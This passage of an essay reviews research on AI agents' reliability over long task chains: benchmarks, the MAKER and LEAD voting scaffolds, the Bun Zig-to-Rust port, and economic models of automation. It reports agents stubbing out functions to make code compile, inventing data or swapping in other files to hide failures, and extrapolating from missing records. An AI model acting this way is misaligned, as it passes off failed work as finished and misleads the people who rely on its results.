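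Self-conditioning implies that the hazard rate rises during a task, but Hamilton found that it falls in METR's data. Both can be right, because the fall may come from METR's mix of easy and hard tasks, while Sinha and colleagues lengthened a single task. METR's agents can also run their code and see when it fails, which the models in the running-total experiment could not do.

It is less clear how often self-conditioning causes failures in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three tests of agents and judged that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation). They acknowledge that deciding which steps were wrong is subjective. An agent that repeats a failed search may be copying its earlier behaviour, or it may be unable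 to find an alternative.

### Where longer tasks break down

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) presents HORIZON, a benchmark that tests longer and more varied chains. The researchers started with tasks that agents could already do and lengthened them, either by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. In all four areas, success held up or declined slowly as the tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites and later with databases and operating systems.

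The robot results are the easiest to compare with $p^n$. GPT-5-mini succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks, then on 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew longer. If errors were independent, success would fall to 41% after about twelve tasks in a row, each with a 93% success rate, but the extension added far less than that. These numbers are noisy because there were only 135 robot runs. In the web and operating-system areas, the researchers also picked starting tasks on which GPT-5-mini had a perfect score in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so part of the later drop would have happened even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

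Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories:

- Environment: a page changes or a command fails, and the agent doesn't notice.
- Instruction: the request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it.
- False assumption: the agent fills in missing information with a guess.
- Planning error: the agent chooses the wrong sub-steps or puts them in the wrong order.
- Catastrophic forgetting: the agent ignores an earlier instruction that is still in its context.
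- Memory limitation: earlier information has dropped out of the context.
- History error accumulation: an early mistake spreads through later steps, as when every analysis reuses a table that wrongly includes deleted records.

| Area | Successful runs | Leading causes, as a share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 24% | Planning 75%, environment 11%, memory 6% |
| Operating systems | 40% | Planning 37%, instruction 26%, environment 17%, memory 15% |
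| Databases | 37% | Planning 79%, false assumption 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 42% | Planning 95% |

Planning was the most common cause of failure for both models. Memory limitation accounted for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude's. Claude more often misjudged the state of the environment, which accounted for 33% of its failures.

Planning errors dominate partly because of how the tests were designed. In the robot tasks, the agent had to write out its entire plan before the arms moved. It couldn't see a dropped cube and adjust, so the plan was almost the only thing it could get wrong.

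Accumulated history errors made up 0.1% of the operating-system failures and none of the others. This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found signs of self-conditioning in between a fifth and a half of the failures they read. Much of the disagreement probably comes from labelling. Under HORIZON's rules, a failure is labelled by what caused the run to first go irretrievably wrong, so a bad plan that led to thirty repeated mistakes could count as a planning error. The labels also come from a language model, which agreed closely with one human expert on 40 failed runs, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two human experts scored only 0.61 with each other, so choosing between the categories involves a good deal of judgement.

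### Whether newer models have closed the gap

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, concludes that skill at the parts doesn't reliably add up to success on the whole, and cites evidence that bigger models alone don't fix this. Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from HORIZON, but they tested only two models, one of them a reduced version of GPT-5, which is weak evidence about scale.

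Khandelwal and Pavlick tested scale more directly, on four kinds of two-step problem. The matched gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with one billion parameters, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion. Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and there was none between 70 billion and 405 billion, which suggests that added size stops helping well before the gap closes.

The loss from combining steps can grow or shrink with model size, depending on how it is measured. In AgentCoMa's results for the Qwen3 family, the gap between solving both parts and solving the whole grew from 18 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 35 points at 32 billion. But the smallest model solved both parts on only 31% of the problems, so its gap could not have exceeded 31 points. As a share of the rate at which each model solved both parts, the gap fell from 60% to 38%.

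Reasoning models had smaller gaps in Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests. The gap was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, but OpenAI discloses too little about these models to establish exactly why. The ordinary models had to answer at once, without written working. That probably explains why they did badly on two-fact questions, while AgentCoMa's models, which could write out their working, had almost no gap on Bamboogle. A model that answers at once may skip the middle step. When a small Llama model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the researchers usually found no sign of the director's name inside the model.

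AgentCoMa is the main evidence that reasoning doesn't solve the problem. The average gap was 27 points for its ordinary models and 32 for those trained with reinforcement learning to reason. These were fairly small open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. A length limit may have cut some answers short, but the models did well on the separate steps under the same limit. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results. Reasoning seems to help most when the model already knows what the steps are, as in the running-total task, and less when it has to notice them.

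All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. METR's time horizons have grown several-fold since GPT-5, so newer models complete longer tasks. But we can't tell from this growth whether the composition gap has narrowed, because better single steps would also lengthen the horizon, and METR doesn't score the parts of its tasks separately.

According to Albayaydh and colleagues, when GPT-4 was tested on TravelPlanner, which asks agents to plan multi-day trips, it often satisfied single requirements, such as the budget, but only 0.6% of its plans met all of them. Stronger reasoning models raised the share to about 10%. The best reported system reached about 65% by combining a reasoning model with separate programs that checked its plans.

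## Splitting work into steps, checking it and recovering from errors

The programs that checked the TravelPlanner plans are part of the scaffold. Engineers also use the scaffold to split work into smaller pieces, repeat doubtful steps and give agents a place to keep notes. If these measures work well enough, premise B could be true of a whole system even though it is false of the model inside it.

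### A million moves without an error

The longest error-free chain comes from a puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built at Cognizant AI Lab that solved the puzzle with twenty disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for twenty. Language models working alone can usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, before their success rate drops to zero.

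MAKER handles each move as follows.

1. The scaffold sends a model a short prompt containing the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model answers with one move and the position that results.
3. The scaffold discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The scaffold keeps asking the same question until one answer has three more votes than any other. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

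Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering. They first tested several models on a random sample of moves. The small models made about as few errors as more expensive reasoning models, so the researchers chose one that was cheap to run. The full solution took more than three million calls and contained no wrong moves.

Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong answers to a step agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. If the scaffold waits for a lead of $k$ votes, and $p$ is above one half, the right answer wins with probability

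$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

To get through $n$ steps with a success rate of at least $s$, the scaffold needs a margin of

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(s^{-1/n}-1\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)} \right\rceil,$$

and if one call costs $c$, the whole run costs about

$$\frac{c\,n\,k}{2p-1}.$$

For a million steps that are each 99% reliable, and a 95% target for the whole run, the top logarithm is about −16.8 and the bottom one about −4.6. Their ratio is 3.65, so the margin has to be 4.

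| Margin | Wrong results per step | Chance of a million correct steps | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically none | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically none | 2.0 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 million |

Each extra vote in the required margin makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer, so the margin grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. A chain of a thousand steps already needs a margin of 3. Making it a thousand times longer multiplies the total number of votes by about 1,300, slightly more than in proportion to its length.

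Voting works only if the pieces are small. If each call had to produce a thousand moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if all thousand moves matched. At 99% reliability per move, that would rarely happen, and by the same model the run would cost about 17,000 times as much.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. In practice, a few moves were much harder for the model than the rest, for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers helped with these moves. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around one time in ten, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate. But when Meyerson and colleagues allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independent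 errors would produce.

A short computer program can solve the same puzzle instantly, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They say they chose the puzzle to find out how many steps in a row a language model can be made to execute.

### What voting requires of the work

MAKER needs a known plan, steps small enough to vote on, and a state that someone can write down in full. Office tasks vary widely in how well they meet these conditions. Entering five thousand supplier invoices into a ledger under written rules comes fairly close to meeting all three, while writing the report on why customers in one region stopped renewing is much further from meeting them.

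Every MAKER prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so the model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. The data scientist has no such strategy. If the first breakdown shows that cancellations rose only among customers on annual contracts, she looks at the contracts next, a step she couldn't have planned on Monday. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution and left what they call insight for later work. They have also tried a version in which agents vote on how to divide up the problem. They call its results on multiplying large numbers promising, but multiplication also has a known method.

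Votes on a disk move are easy to count because two answers are either identical or not. Two agents asked for the same database query will probably write it differently, but the scaffold can run both versions and compare the resulting tables. Two drafts of a paragraph explaining the cancellations will almost never match. Another model could judge whether they mean the same thing, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, but it would sometimes be wrong too. Voting also can't catch a mistake that every call makes. If every call takes "active customer" to include people who stopped paying in January, voting will select the wrong table.

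The state of the puzzle fits on a line or two. For the renewal report, the tables and the draft are easy to save, but the next step may also depend on why the analyst rejected an earlier table, or on a remark in a meeting that the region had changed its billing system. Whoever decides what to pass on has to know which of these details will matter.

### Hard steps and the no-recovery bottleneck

On a second puzzle, the method failed on a much shorter chain, even though the plan was known and the state was easy to write down. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested models on Checkers Jumping, in which $n$ red and $n$ blue pieces on a single row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. The solution takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. They gave o4-mini the strategy, asked for one move per call, and accepted a move once it led the vote by three. The model solved 76% of puzzles with eleven pieces a side,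 16% with twelve and none with thirteen, which take only 195 moves.

The errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move, so voting could correct the mistakes. In Checkers Jumping, the model almost always got most moves right, but it got some wrong more than half the time. When it failed, it usually picked the right move but wrote the new board incorrectly, dropping one piece from a long row of identical ones.

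When a model gets a step wrong more often than right, extra votes make the right answer less likely to win. By MAKER's formula, if the model gets a step right 40% of the time, voting picks the right answer 23% of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it must lead by ten. A 195-move chain with one such step and no other errors would have an average accuracy of 99.7% per step, so testers who looked only at the average would expect voting to work.

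Pushkin and Abbé call this the *no-recovery bottleneck*. Each call sees only the current board, so once the board is wrong, later calls start from it and have no history to help them correct it. Splitting the work into fewer, longer calls can therefore work better. GPT-5.2 did better on the larger puzzles when it could choose how many moves to make per call than when it made one move per call. Some moves were hard for it only at the start of a call. In the fifteen-piece puzzle, it got its hardest move right half the time when a call started there, and every time when the call started two moves earlier. A record of correct moves makes the next one more likely to be right, which is the reverse of the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

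LEAD, short for Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition, combines the two approaches. The scaffold first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they differ, it samples runs of eight moves, some starting from the current board and some from the previous one. It discards any run that contradicts moves already made and counts each remaining run's move at the disputed step as a vote. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56% of the twelve-piece puzzles and 76% of the thirteen-piece ones. The votes from runs starting at the previous board mattered most. Without them, it solved 4% of the twelve-piece puzzles and none of the thirteen-piece ones.

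The improvement requires much more computation. A thirteen-piece solution took about 7 million tokens (36,000 per move), compared with 1.5 million for plain voting. LEAD also checks for errors only where answers disagree, so it misses any error that every call makes. Such shared errors were so frequent on the largest puzzles that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial votes to 70.

The researchers deliberately allowed no outside tools. A program that counted the squares on the board after each move would have caught most of o4-mini's errors on the hard steps with very little computation, because a board with a missing piece is one square short. Most work has a few properties that are this easy to check, and a scaffold that checks them doesn't need to rely on disagreement among the model's answers to find errors.

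### Visible errors and silent ones

An agent can repair only the errors it notices. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by deliberately breaking the tools that agents were using. The benchmark has 382 tasks drawn from 100 professional scenarios, such as triaging emergency patients and processing customs declarations. Another language model simulates the hospital system or customs database and answers the agent's requests.

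In one condition, some requests failed with a clear error message, such as a timeout. In another, some requests returned an answer that looked normal but had missing fields, old values or only the first item or two of a list. A third condition mixed both kinds of fault. By default, each task had two faults. Each fault lasted for two requests in a row, after which another request returned the correct data.

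| Tasks completed | No faults | Visible errors | Silent faults | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 67.5% | 62.6% | 53.4% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 73.3% | 63.1% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 68.1% | 53.9% | 63.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 50.0% | 40.6% | 40.1% |

Visible errors lowered the models' average score by about 5 points and silent faults lowered it by about 14. All nine models did worse with silent faults than with visible ones. Hu and colleagues also rank silent faults as harder than the mixture, but the averages are only a point apart and five of the nine models did worse on the mixture.

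One task was to check whether the income from a block of fifteen flats was at least 1.20 times its debt payments, as the lender required. The database returned records for only two flats. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the problem, repeated the query, received all fifteen records and correctly calculated a ratio of 1.19, just short of the requirement. Kimi K2.5 also repeated the query, but the fault was still active and it got the same two records. It then extrapolated from those two flats to the other thirteen and reported a ratio of 1.72, well above the requirement. Hu and colleagues describe this as accepting truncated data, but Kimi had detected that records were missing. Its mistake was to fill the gap with a guess instead of trying again or reporting that the data were incomplete.

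A second source, a property record giving the number of flats, exposed the fault. The agent could catch the query that leaves out every customer who pays by invoice in the same way, by comparing the query's total with the finance department's.

These scores depend on the simulator. When GPT-5.2 simulated the environment instead of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it invented business rules and empty hospital rooms, and eight agents averaged 29% with no deliberate faults. The difference in scores between visible and silent faults is more reliable than the scores, because the same simulator was used for both types of fault.

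### Passing work from one context to the next

A long assignment eventually produces more text than a model's context can hold. The scaffold then selects what remains available to the model. Each such selection is a *hand-off*, even when the same model continues the work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, describes several ways to make this selection.

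In the simplest method, the model writes a short summary of the work so far when the context is nearly full, and a new context starts from that summary. A variant called folding replaces each finished part of the work with its result and keeps the unfinished part in full. With either method, any omitted detail is lost unless the scaffold saved it elsewhere. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that general-purpose summaries drop details that a later step needs. For example, a summary of the renewal analysis might read "customer table complete, 41,200 rows" but omit a doubt about the invoice customers that was in the earlier context. The next context would then start from a table that appears to be finished.

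An agent can avoid some of this loss by writing its plan, decisions and open questions to files or a database and looking them up when it needs them. The details survive, but the agent has to find the right note, and the note has to be up to date. Chen and colleagues report a test in which seven memory systems averaged 27.9% accuracy on questions about facts that kept changing. Changing facts are a bigger problem for an agent that does a job for months than for one writing a single report.

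A scaffold can also give parts of the work to sub-agents. A lead agent writes a brief, another agent carries it out in its own context, and the lead gets back only the result. This keeps a mistake in one part from cluttering the context for the others. But the sub-agent gets only the information in the brief, and the lead gets no record of the uncertainties and failed attempts behind the result. Chen and colleagues note that splitting work more elaborately can make an agent less reliable, because the instructions for a step may not match what the step requires.

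All of these methods involve the trade-off that LEAD makes on a small scale. A short, clean context keeps the model's earlier mistakes from affecting its later steps, but it also removes the information the model would need to find those mistakes.

According to Chen and colleagues, models don't reliably improve their reasoning when asked to review it without outside evidence, and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison of three models, the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest corrected only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that the errors a strong model still makes are the difficult ones. Correction works better when something outside the model, such as a failed program, shows that there is an error.

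### A port with a million checks

The best example of long work with outside checks is the port of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving 535,496 lines of code in eleven days in May 2026, using about 50 agent workflows and up to 64 copies of Claude at once. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

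The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, and they could test whether the new version behaved as the old one was supposed to. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on every platform, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were actually running.

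Earlier, Sumner had spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. The results went into a guide that all the agents followed. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of code, one agent wrote it and at least two others, in separate contexts, looked only for reasons it might be wrong. The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through as a list. Sumner spent most of the eleven days reading the agents' output, and when he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions and let the agents redo the work.

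He had to do this several times. Early on, agents sharing the same files undid each other's changes. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which let the code compile but would have left Bun broken. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

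Nineteen known faults still got through, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One arose because the port contained a temporary value, with a comment leaving the real one to a later phase, and nobody replaced it before the merge. As a result, Bun could store only 270,272 long filenames, down from 8.4 million. Some real projects needed more than that, but no test covered this case.

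Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, so his account isn't neutral. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found some outside confirmation that the new version is in use. His own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a version of Bun newer than any on Bun's public release page.

The port is strong evidence that agents can complete a very long chain of steps under the right conditions, which here resembled MAKER's. The old code specified what the new code had to do, most of the work could be divided by file, and the files held the state. Sumner supplied the rest of the plan and noticed when the process was going wrong.

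### When nothing fails visibly

Office work often has no equivalent of Bun's tests. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared agents with 48 freelance professionals on sixteen tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three freelancers did each task while software recorded their screens and actions. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the coding agent OpenHands running on each of two models.

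The agents were 88 to 97% faster than the professionals and cost 90 to 96% less, but their work was worse. They wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual design, which people do by looking at the screen. Most worryingly, they sometimes hid their failures. Some invented data to deliver a plausible result. Others couldn't read the client's files, so they used a research tool to find different ones and worked from those.

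An invented figure in a spreadsheet produces no error message, and every later step can go smoothly. The empty functions in the Bun port were a similar failure, since in both cases the agent couldn't do part of the job and produced something that looked finished instead. The Bun agents used a model about a year newer, so better models haven't removed the tendency. But an empty function makes a test fail, whereas a made-up expense total goes into the report unless someone compares it with the receipts.

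That comparison takes time. Wang and colleagues found that professionals worked 24.3% faster when they used AI to help with parts of their usual process, but 17.7% slower when they handed the work over to AI, largely because they had to check and debug its output.

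## Why a job is more than a list of tasks

A list of a professional's tasks does not include the time she would spend checking an AI system's work, because there is nothing to check until she hands a task over. This is a problem for premise C, that doing the listed tasks in sequence amounts to doing the job. The value of one part of a job and the cost of giving that part to someone else depend on the other parts, and economists have several models of how.

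### A product instead of a sum

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, production needs many tasks, and the value of the result depends on their qualities multiplied together. If $q_i$ is the quality of task $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, output is proportional to

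$$Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n.$$

Nine tasks done at quality 0.99 and one at 0.5 give an output of about 0.46, although the average quality is 0.94. Raising the weak task to 0.99 would nearly double output, while making one of the good tasks perfect would add 1%. The formula has the same form as $p^n$, but the tasks don't have to follow one another, and $q$ can measure how good the work is as well as whether it is correct.

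The model makes gaps in a task list much more serious. Suppose an agent does all sixteen of the data scientist's listed tasks perfectly but does a seventeenth, unlisted task at half quality. The agent loses about 3% of the job's value if the job is a sum of equal parts, but half if it is a product.

Few jobs are pure products, where failing at any one task means failing at the whole job. A data scientist who files her time sheets late can still deliver a sound analysis. But exposure scores add up a job's tasks, and a sum also describes most skilled work poorly.

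### How automation moves a worker's time

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one of her tasks, she spends the freed hours on the others and does them better. Alex Imas and a co-author, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explain the model using a simple case in which quality is proportional to the time spent. A worker has $h$ hours and produces quality $a$ per hour. If machines do $k$ of her $n$ tasks at quality $\theta$, and she divides her time evenly among the rest, output is

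$$Y = \theta^k\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Suppose a job has three tasks, the worker has three hours, and $a = 1$. A machine can do any of the tasks at quality 2 and costs 5 units of output to rent.

| Tasks automated | Output | Rent | Output minus rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Two | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Three | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 15 | −7 |

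This example shows all three of Gans and Goldfarb's results. Judging tasks one at a time is misleading, because renting one machine loses money but renting two makes a profit. Firms may also automate several tasks at once even if the machines improve smoothly. Here the firm rents no machines until their quality passes about 1.9, and then it rents two. Finally, the worker's income can rise, because she now spends all three hours on one task, the machines multiply its value, and the firm has twice as much left over to pay her from.

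Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. The job in the example would score as at least two-thirds exposed, yet the worker has become more valuable. She is also hard to replace in her last task, because she now does it at quality 3. The firm would keep her until the machines reached a quality of about 3.4, and would then automate the whole job. The value of a worker in this position rises for years and then disappears all at once, so a rising wage is poor evidence that her job is safe.

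Imas and his co-author also conclude that jobs with fewer tasks are easier to automate away. A management consultant has seven or eight tasks that depend on one another, so software that does two of them doesn't replace the consultant. A long-haul truck driver's job is mostly driving, so a firm that automates that one task saves the entire wage. Workers who become more productive can still lose their jobs if lower prices don't bring in enough new orders, because the firm then needs fewer people.

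The simple version of the model exaggerates how much extra time helps. It assumes that doubling the hours spent on a task always doubles the quality, but a presentation that gets three times as many hours is rarely three times as good. Because of this assumption, the model implies that automating one task in a ten-task job raises output even if the machine does that task only 39% as well as the worker did.

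### The cost of an AI chain

Kremer's formula does not depend on the order of the tasks. Order is central to the model by Demirer and colleagues, which measures each way of doing a step by the human time it requires.

- *Manual*: a person does the step without AI, which takes time $t_i^M$.
- *Augmented*: AI does the step, and a person writes the request and checks the result. Each attempt takes the person $t_i^A$ and succeeds with probability $q_i$. She repeats it until it succeeds, so the expected time is $t_i^A/q_i$.
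- *Automated*: AI does the step unchecked inside a chain, so it takes no human time of its own.

Demirer and colleagues use "task" for whatever a person handles as one unit, either a single manual step or an entire AI chain. An AI chain might include what most people would call several tasks, such as fetching data and drafting a report.

If an AI chain runs from step $\ell$ to step $r$, an attempt succeeds only when every step does, but the person checks only step $r$. The expected cost is

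$$\frac{t_r^A}{q_\ell \times q_{\ell+1} \times \dots \times q_r}.$$

A longer chain needs more attempts, but each attempt still takes only one check. The times in Demirer and colleagues' three-step example can be read as minutes.

| Step | By hand | One check | AI success rate | With AI, checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

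When each step is handled separately, the first two are faster by hand and the last is faster with AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three as one chain, the average time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The chain fails about three times in four, so the person checks almost four results on average, but each check takes only four minutes and she never has to spend 25 minutes on the first step.

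Giving the middle step to AI is surprising because AI usually gets it wrong. If AI did only the middle and last steps, the total would rise to 39.8 minutes. The middle step is worth including because it connects the first step to the end of the chain. As long as a person does the middle step, she also has to do or check the first one. Comparing a person and an AI system on each task therefore doesn't settle which of them should do it.

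### The same steps in a different order

Another example uses four steps, two of them easy for AI and two hard. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, and AI succeeds 30% of the time. None of the four is worth giving to AI on its own, because even an easy one would take 6 / 0.7, or 8.6 minutes, compared with 8 by hand.

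If the two easy steps are adjacent, AI can do both with one check in 6 / (0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2, minutes instead of 16. The whole job falls from 28 minutes to 24.2. If easy and hard steps alternate, every chain includes a hard step. The fastest chain, an easy step followed by a hard one, takes 16.7 minutes, compared with 14 by hand, so the person does everything herself and the job still takes 28 minutes. Both orders would get the same exposure score.

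Demirer and colleagues summarise the effect of order in a *fragmentation index*. To see what it measures, imagine a manager who knows in advance which steps AI will get right on its first attempt. She groups each unbroken run of those steps under one check and handles the others separately. The index is the expected cost of her plan. If every check takes one unit of time and every step takes at least that long by hand, it equals

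$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-q_i)\min\left\{t_i^M,\tfrac{1}{q_i}\right\}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}q_i-\sum_{i=2}^{m}q_{i-1}q_i.$$

Only the last sum depends on the order of the steps. It multiplies the success rates of each pair of neighbouring steps and adds the products, and a larger sum means a lower cost. With the success rates from the four-step example, the sum is 0.79 when the easy steps come first and 0.63 when they alternate with the hard ones. The index is a rough guide, since the proof guarantees only that it lies between 0.25 and 1.25 times the true minimum cost.

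### Why the gains come in jumps

Demirer and colleagues use the middle and last steps of the three-step example to show what happens as AI improves. They use one number, $\alpha$, for the general quality of AI. The easy step succeeds with probability $\alpha$ and the hard one with probability $\alpha^{11}$.

| AI quality $\alpha$ | Cheapest arrangement | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Both steps by hand | 14.0 |
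| 0.60 | AI does the easy step | 12.7 |
| 0.80 | AI does the easy step | 11.0 |
| 0.90 | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both in one chain | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | AI does both in one chain | 4.5 |

Below 0.5, better AI makes no difference. Between 0.5 and about 0.92 it helps, but each improvement saves less than the last. Just above 0.92 the chain becomes the cheapest arrangement, and a small improvement in AI then saves nearly thirty times as much as it did just below. The switch to the chain is sudden, but the total cost doesn't drop suddenly when it happens.

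The hard step also goes directly from manual to automated, without a stage in which a person uses AI for it and checks the result. An employer who watched only that step would see no use of AI until the step was automated. Small savings from AI so far are therefore weak evidence that large ones are far off, but they aren't evidence that large ones are near either. In a job whose hard steps are scattered, AI might have to improve a lot to reach the next threshold.

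### Assumptions behind the chain formula

The formula depends on several assumptions that favour long chains. One is that failures on different steps are independent, which the composition gap gives reason to doubt. The conclusion of the three-step example holds even without this assumption. If the chain worked only two-thirds as often as the product of the success rates implies, it would take 23.4 minutes, still well below 35.4.

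The assumption that repeated attempts are independent causes a larger error. The formula assumes that, at a 26% success rate, about four attempts will be enough. But METR's results for GPT-5 showed that an agent can fail some tasks every time. Suppose the chain always works on 26% of assignments and never works on the others. The sensible policy is then to try once, check the result, and go back to the old arrangement if it is bad. That takes 30.4 minutes on average, so about three-quarters of the saving is lost.

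In the model, the person also retries until the result is right, so she must always be able to recognise a wrong one. If her check instead caught four out of five bad results, 37% of the results she accepted would be wrong, because the chain produces so many bad ones. If the chain succeeded 95% of the time, about 1% of the results she accepted would be wrong. Chains that usually fail are useful only where checks are nearly perfect, as they can be when a program runs a large suite of tests. It is much harder to notice that a finished report leaves out a group of customers.

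Finally, in the model, checking a whole chain takes no longer than checking its last step. This is hard to accept in the three-step example, where checking the first step separately takes 25 minutes, but a four-minute check at the end of the chain is supposed to reveal any mistake made in that first step. To find the missing invoice customers, for example, the data scientist has to go back and check the data.

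Demirer and colleagues discuss this objection in a footnote, arguing that chaining would still save time as long as the extra checking for each added step takes less time than the step would on its own. But the person has to do the extra checking on every attempt, and a chain that often fails needs many attempts. Adding three minutes of checking for each automated step, less than either step would take by hand, raises the time for the full chain from 15.6 minutes to 39.0. A chain of only the first two steps would still save time, at 27.3 minutes, so the general argument for chaining holds, though the best chain is shorter.

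### Evidence on where people use AI

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions: that AI does neighbouring steps more often than expected by chance, that a step is more likely to be done by AI if its neighbours are, and that jobs whose exposed steps are scattered use AI less than their exposure suggests.

Their main sample covers 872 O*NET occupations with about 18,000 tasks, each treated as a step. They used GPT-5-mini to put the tasks in order. They measured exposure with human ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which classify 44% of the tasks as exposed. They measured actual use with Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude to O*NET tasks. By that measure, people used AI for 13% of the tasks.

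The second sample comes from a catalogue of business processes published by the American Productivity & Quality Center, a business research organisation. The catalogue lists steps in practitioners' own order. Demirer and colleagues used 525 groups of activities from it, containing 13,482 steps. The catalogue has no data on AI, so they matched each step to the O*NET task with the most similar wording and copied that task's labels. Only 15% of the steps had a close enough match. They treated the rest as neither exposed to AI nor done by it, which left only 4% of all the steps labelled as AI work.

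| Prediction | O*NET, ordered by a language model | Process catalogue, ordered by practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orders | Average run of 1.16 steps, compared with 1.09 in random orders |
| AI use spreads to neighbours | 4 to 6 percentage points more likely beside an AI step | Too few comparable steps to test |
| Scattered exposure lowers AI use | No detectable effect | 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less use for each standard deviation of fragmentation |

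The runs average 1.45 steps, so at least 55% of them are a single step, and few could amount to a job. For the neighbour test, Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the one before or after it was. Allowing for differences between types of occupation or activity reduced the effect to between 4 and 6 points, which is still considerable when the overall rate is 13%. Tasks two places away had no clear effect.

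The result for scattered exposure is less certain. It appears only in the process catalogue, and its size depends on how similar the wording had to be to count as a match. Without controls for the type of process, the estimate ranged from −0.63 to −0.11 across the cut-offs the researchers tried, though it is somewhat reassuring that it was always negative.

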